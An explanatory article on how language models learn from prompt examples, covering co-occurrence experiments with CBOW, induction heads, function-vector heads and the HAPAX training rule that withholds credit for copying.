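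To test co-occurrence by itself, Wibisono and Wang used continuous bag of words (CBOW), one of the methods behind word2vec. CBOW has no attention heads and ignores word order. It gives each word two vectors, u for when the word is a candidate answer and v for when it is part of the context. It then predicts a missing word from the average of the context:

P(word k) ∝ exp(u_k · average of v over the other words)

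The training text was 1,770 artificial sentences about ten countries. Some link a country to its capital, as in "Paramaribo is the vibrant heart of Suriname", and the capital can come before or after the country. Others link a country to its Olympic code, as in "Gabon (GAB) protects its diverse rainforests and wildlife", and the code always comes directly after the country. Wibisono and Wang trained a small five-layer transformer on the same text. The table shows accuracy by number of examples.

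| Model and task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW, capitals | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| CBOW, codes | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Transformer, capitals | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Transformer, codes | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The query country occurs with both its capital and its code in the training data, so the examples help determine which one CBOW predicts. Many training sentences contained two capitals or two codes, but none mixed them, so "Paramaribo" in a prompt makes other capitals more likely and "GAB" makes other codes more likely. With one code example, CBOW got only 15% right, probably because it tended to predict capitals by default. Each further code example shifted its predictions towards codes.

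### Why extra examples can hurt

On capitals, CBOW's accuracy started at 0.82 and fell to 0.65 as examples were added, probably because the model averages the words in the prompt. The query is one of three words when there is one example and one of eleven when there are five. Its influence on the average therefore shrinks, although it is the only word that indicates which capital is right. For codes, the growing evidence about which relation to use outweighed this loss.

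Wibisono and Wang derive an exact limit for a simpler case with one relation, in which every training sentence contains exactly one pair and the model minimises squared error. With ℓ examples in the prompt, CBOW answers correctly only if

2ℓ + 1 < KL(S−1)³ / [(K+L)(S−2)²(S−1) + K(S−2)(S−1)² − 2(S−2)⁴]

K is the number of pairs, L is the number of filler words in the vocabulary, and S is the length of each training sentence. With K = 10, L = 20 and S = 8, the right-hand side of the inequality is about 8.7. CBOW should therefore succeed with three examples, where 2ℓ + 1 is 7, and fail with four, where it is 9. In the experiments, accuracy was 100% with two examples and 0% with four. Beyond the limit, the model predicts a filler word.

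The number of examples CBOW can handle depends on the training text. When equal shares of the sentences contained no pairs, one pair and two pairs, CBOW trained with the usual loss succeeded with six examples and failed with eight. Wibisono and Wang point out that large language models generally improve with more examples, and they don't argue that transformers learn from prompts through co-occurrence.

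The small transformer depended heavily on where the words appeared. It did well on codes, which directly follow the country in both the training text and the prompts, but never got more than 34% of capitals right. Another experiment showed that fixed positions were not enough. Its basic sentences had six words, with the capital first and the country last, as in "Paramaribo stands as capital of Suriname". A transformer trained on this text got no capitals right, whether the prompt gave one example or as many as five. The training text put four words between the capital and the country, while the prompts put them side by side.

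The ordinary text used to train a large model is much more varied. It includes "Paris, France", tables of capitals and quiz answers, as well as full sentences, so the failure probably reflects the narrow training text more than a limit of transformers. CBOW's success is also hard to generalise, because more than nine in ten of its training sentences contained two pairs of the same kind, which already makes them close to few-shot prompts.

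Co-occurrence is a more plausible explanation for capitals and antonyms than for past tenses, where a model can learn a pattern that carries over to new verbs. Wibisono and Wang tested a very simple pattern of this kind, using four-token sequences whose last token repeats the first. Transformers with positional information completed new sequences perfectly when every token had come first in some training sequence, but their accuracy was zero when the test sequences began with tokens that had never come first in training.

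### Continuing a repeated pattern

Larger models learn to repeat arbitrary sequences using attention heads that Elhage and colleagues named induction heads. In the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a head in an early layer copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "sat" records that "cat" came before it. At the second "cat", an induction head in a later layer finds the position with that record and makes "sat" more likely as the next word.

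*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour on a random sequence of tokens that appears twice. During the repeat, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and raises that token's probability. The model can't have memorised a random sequence, so the heads must apply a general procedure.

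Olsson and colleagues propose that induction heads may account for most in-context learning, even in large models. They studied 34 transformers throughout training. Induction heads formed early, during a short period in which the models also became much better at using earlier text. Changes to the architecture that shifted when the heads formed also shifted when the improvement occurred, and removing the heads from small models greatly reduced their ability to use earlier text. The researchers describe their evidence for large models as correlational.

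In the capitals prompt, a literal induction head would look back from the final arrow to the earlier arrows and promote "Paris", "Nairobi" and "Lima". This would push the model towards answering with a city, but the wrong one. Olsson and colleagues therefore suggest that some heads match more loosely, so that "Peru → Lima" can guide the answer for "Japan" because the countries are similar. Even then, the model has to supply "Tokyo" from its weights.

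Also, they measure in-context learning by the drop in prediction loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, not by accuracy on word tasks. A model that merely repeats names and phrases from earlier in the text will do well on this measure.

### Which heads the word tasks depend on

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every head on both behaviours and took the top 2% for each. The two groups shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. But heads in either group typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other behaviour, so the scores were related.

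This relationship makes it harder to learn what induction heads do by removing them, since some of the removed heads may also carry task information. Todd and colleagues had found a similar mixture in GPT-J. Some of the most influential heads behaved as induction heads on repeated random tokens. Others attended to the examples' outputs in few-shot prompts but showed no induction pattern on random tokens.

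Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and did the reverse. To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average output. In models with more than a billion weights, removing function-vector heads substantially lowered accuracy on ten-shot prompts, while removing induction heads lowered it about as little as removing random heads did. On the loss measure that Olsson and colleagues used, removing induction heads had the larger effect in all but the smallest models.

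The few-shot test somewhat favors the function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt chose them for their effect on few-shot answers but chose the induction heads for their attention to random tokens. Using different tasks to choose and test the heads reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. Still, the small effect of the remaining induction heads is hard to reconcile with the idea that literal copying drives performance on these tasks.

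Copying could still matter earlier, during training. In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function-vector heads first behaved as induction heads, then gradually lost that behaviour. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction.

They suggest that a head may first learn to copy through induction, then develop a more useful way to carry information about the task. This doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never behaved as induction heads. Alternatively, the changing heads may combine induction with another mechanism, and their induction scores may fall as they acquire other functions. If so, function-vector heads with low induction scores should matter less, but removing them still hurt performance considerably.

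Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, long before the function-vector heads were strong. This timing is compatible with the idea that function-vector heads develop from induction heads, but it is weak evidence because many abilities improve together early in training. A better test would be to train a model on data that gives it little reason to copy, and check whether function-vector heads still form.

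### Training without credit for copying

*In-Context Learning Without Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, November 2025; also titled *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*) describes such a test, called HAPAX. Under HAPAX, a token doesn't count towards training if it completes a pair of neighbouring tokens that has already appeared in the passage. If "the Dursleys" appears twice, the model still receives the second "Dursleys" as context but isn't trained to predict it.

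The rule excluded 31.7% of tokens. Şahin and colleagues trained two billion-weight models, one with the rule and one without it. The model trained with the rule, HAPAX, was 66% less accurate at continuing repeated random sequences. On a task that requires copying the first of three listed items, HAPAX was 19.1% accurate, compared with 94.9% for the ordinary model.

Şahin and colleagues also trained a stricter version, which ignores tokens when a pair merely resembles an earlier one. It excluded 52.5% of tokens and reduced accuracy on repeated sequences by 89%. They did not train a strict version of the larger model. The table gives accuracy with five examples.

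| Model | Antonyms | Capitals | Past tenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights, ordinary | 0.7% | 29.6% | 55.3% |
| 1 billion weights, HAPAX | 2.2% | 42.3% | 78.2% |
| 1 billion weights, strict HAPAX | 7.3% | 29.1% | 38.9% |
| 2.8 billion weights, ordinary | 2.3% | 48.7% | 67.9% |
| 2.8 billion weights, HAPAX | 7.9% | 61.4% | 71.3% |

The one-billion-parameter HAPAX model did better on all three tasks, although fewer tokens counted towards its training. The larger one also did better, but the difference on past tenses was not statistically significant. The antonym scores are too low to show much about inference in any of these models.

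The smaller HAPAX model averaged 19.5% on 34 tasks whose answers don't have to come from the prompt, about a point below the ordinary model. Leaving out examples that contained the query's answer raised the HAPAX model's score to 22.1% and lowered the ordinary model's. This change made almost no difference on antonyms, capitals and past tenses.

HAPAX removes the reward for copying, but it also teaches the model to avoid whatever followed a token before, because only new continuations count towards training when that token appears again. In a capitals prompt, "Paris", "Nairobi" and "Lima" have each followed an arrow, so a HAPAX model should be less likely to give one of them as the capital of Japan. That would raise its score even if it were no better at inferring the rule. This avoidance would also explain why its accuracy at matching musicians to instruments fell from 23.9% to 1.4%, since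 that task has only four possible answers, which often repeat.

For this reason, the improvement on capitals and past tenses is weak evidence that copying interferes with inferring a rule, and better evidence that a model can learn to infer rules without being rewarded for copying. The strict version supports this, since it could barely copy but named almost as many capitals as the ordinary model. It could have scored lower on past tenses because it had fewer tokens to learn from. It also treats similar tokens as repeats, so it may have excluded many related verb forms.

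The HAPAX model also developed function-vector heads, so strong copying doesn't seem necessary for them to develop. But the attention pattern behind copying partly remained. On repeated random sequences, the ten HAPAX heads that best matched earlier tokens put an average of 40% of their attention on the token that copying would predict, compared with 61% in the ordinary model. Six of the ten made that token less likely. Finding a matching position could therefore still help function-vector heads develop, even if copying the word found there does not.

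Şahin and colleagues had first tried to penalise the attention pattern directly, but the model learned to copy by attending to a neighbouring position. They found that the pattern forms easily. When they gave an untrained model the output of one layer from a partly trained model, which included information about previous tokens, some of the later heads began to show a weak form of the pattern.

### How far small models are a guide

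In Yin and Steinhardt's smallest model, a Pythia model with 70 million weights, removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy about as much as removing function-vector heads. As models grew, removing function-vector heads hurt accuracy increasingly more than removing induction heads. This trend, measured only up to 7 billion weights, makes it risky to explain large models by the circuits of tiny ones. Design may matter as well as size, since Llama 2 7B had unusually low function-vector scores.

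The HAPAX models are larger, but they were trained only briefly. Şahin and colleagues used the Pythia settings and stopped after 20,000 steps for the smaller models and 25,000 for the larger ones, not long after function-vector heads typically appear. In Hendel and colleagues' tests, the fully trained Pythia 2.8B got 76% of antonyms right when given examples, while the ordinary model of the same size in the HAPAX study got 2.3%. The word lists and scoring differ, but such a large gap probably comes mostly from the shorter training. HAPAX therefore shows how the ability can begin to develop, but not whether copying would matter in a longer run.

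Artificial text can also cause failures that have little to do with how models learn from ordinary language. Wibisono and Wang trained transformers on sequences such as "abacdc", each with exactly one filler token inserted somewhere before the end. The models did very badly on prompts without a filler. Even a perfect predictor of the training text would fail on these prompts, because if the first five tokens contain no filler, the sixth has to be one. When the training text instead had a block of three fillers that left the repeated patterns intact, a small transformer with learned positions got at least 95% right.

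In *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, Azizian and Hasan (2025) present a theory in which heavy-tailed training data, where extreme cases are relatively common, helps a model select the right task when conditions change but makes it generalise worse, especially with little data. They tested the theory on numerical processes, so how it applies to antonyms or capitals is uncertain.

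Some in-context learning doesn't require training on ordinary language. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) reports that a model trained on sequences generated through self-play improved on all six of its in-context tasks. Fixed artificial data worked less well. One kind had little effect, and another, based on a grammar, helped with recalling paired items but only weakly with the other tasks. Varied training sequences may therefore be enough to teach a model to look for structure in a prompt. The tasks include reversing a string and simulating a stack, which, unlike naming capital cities, don't require stored facts.
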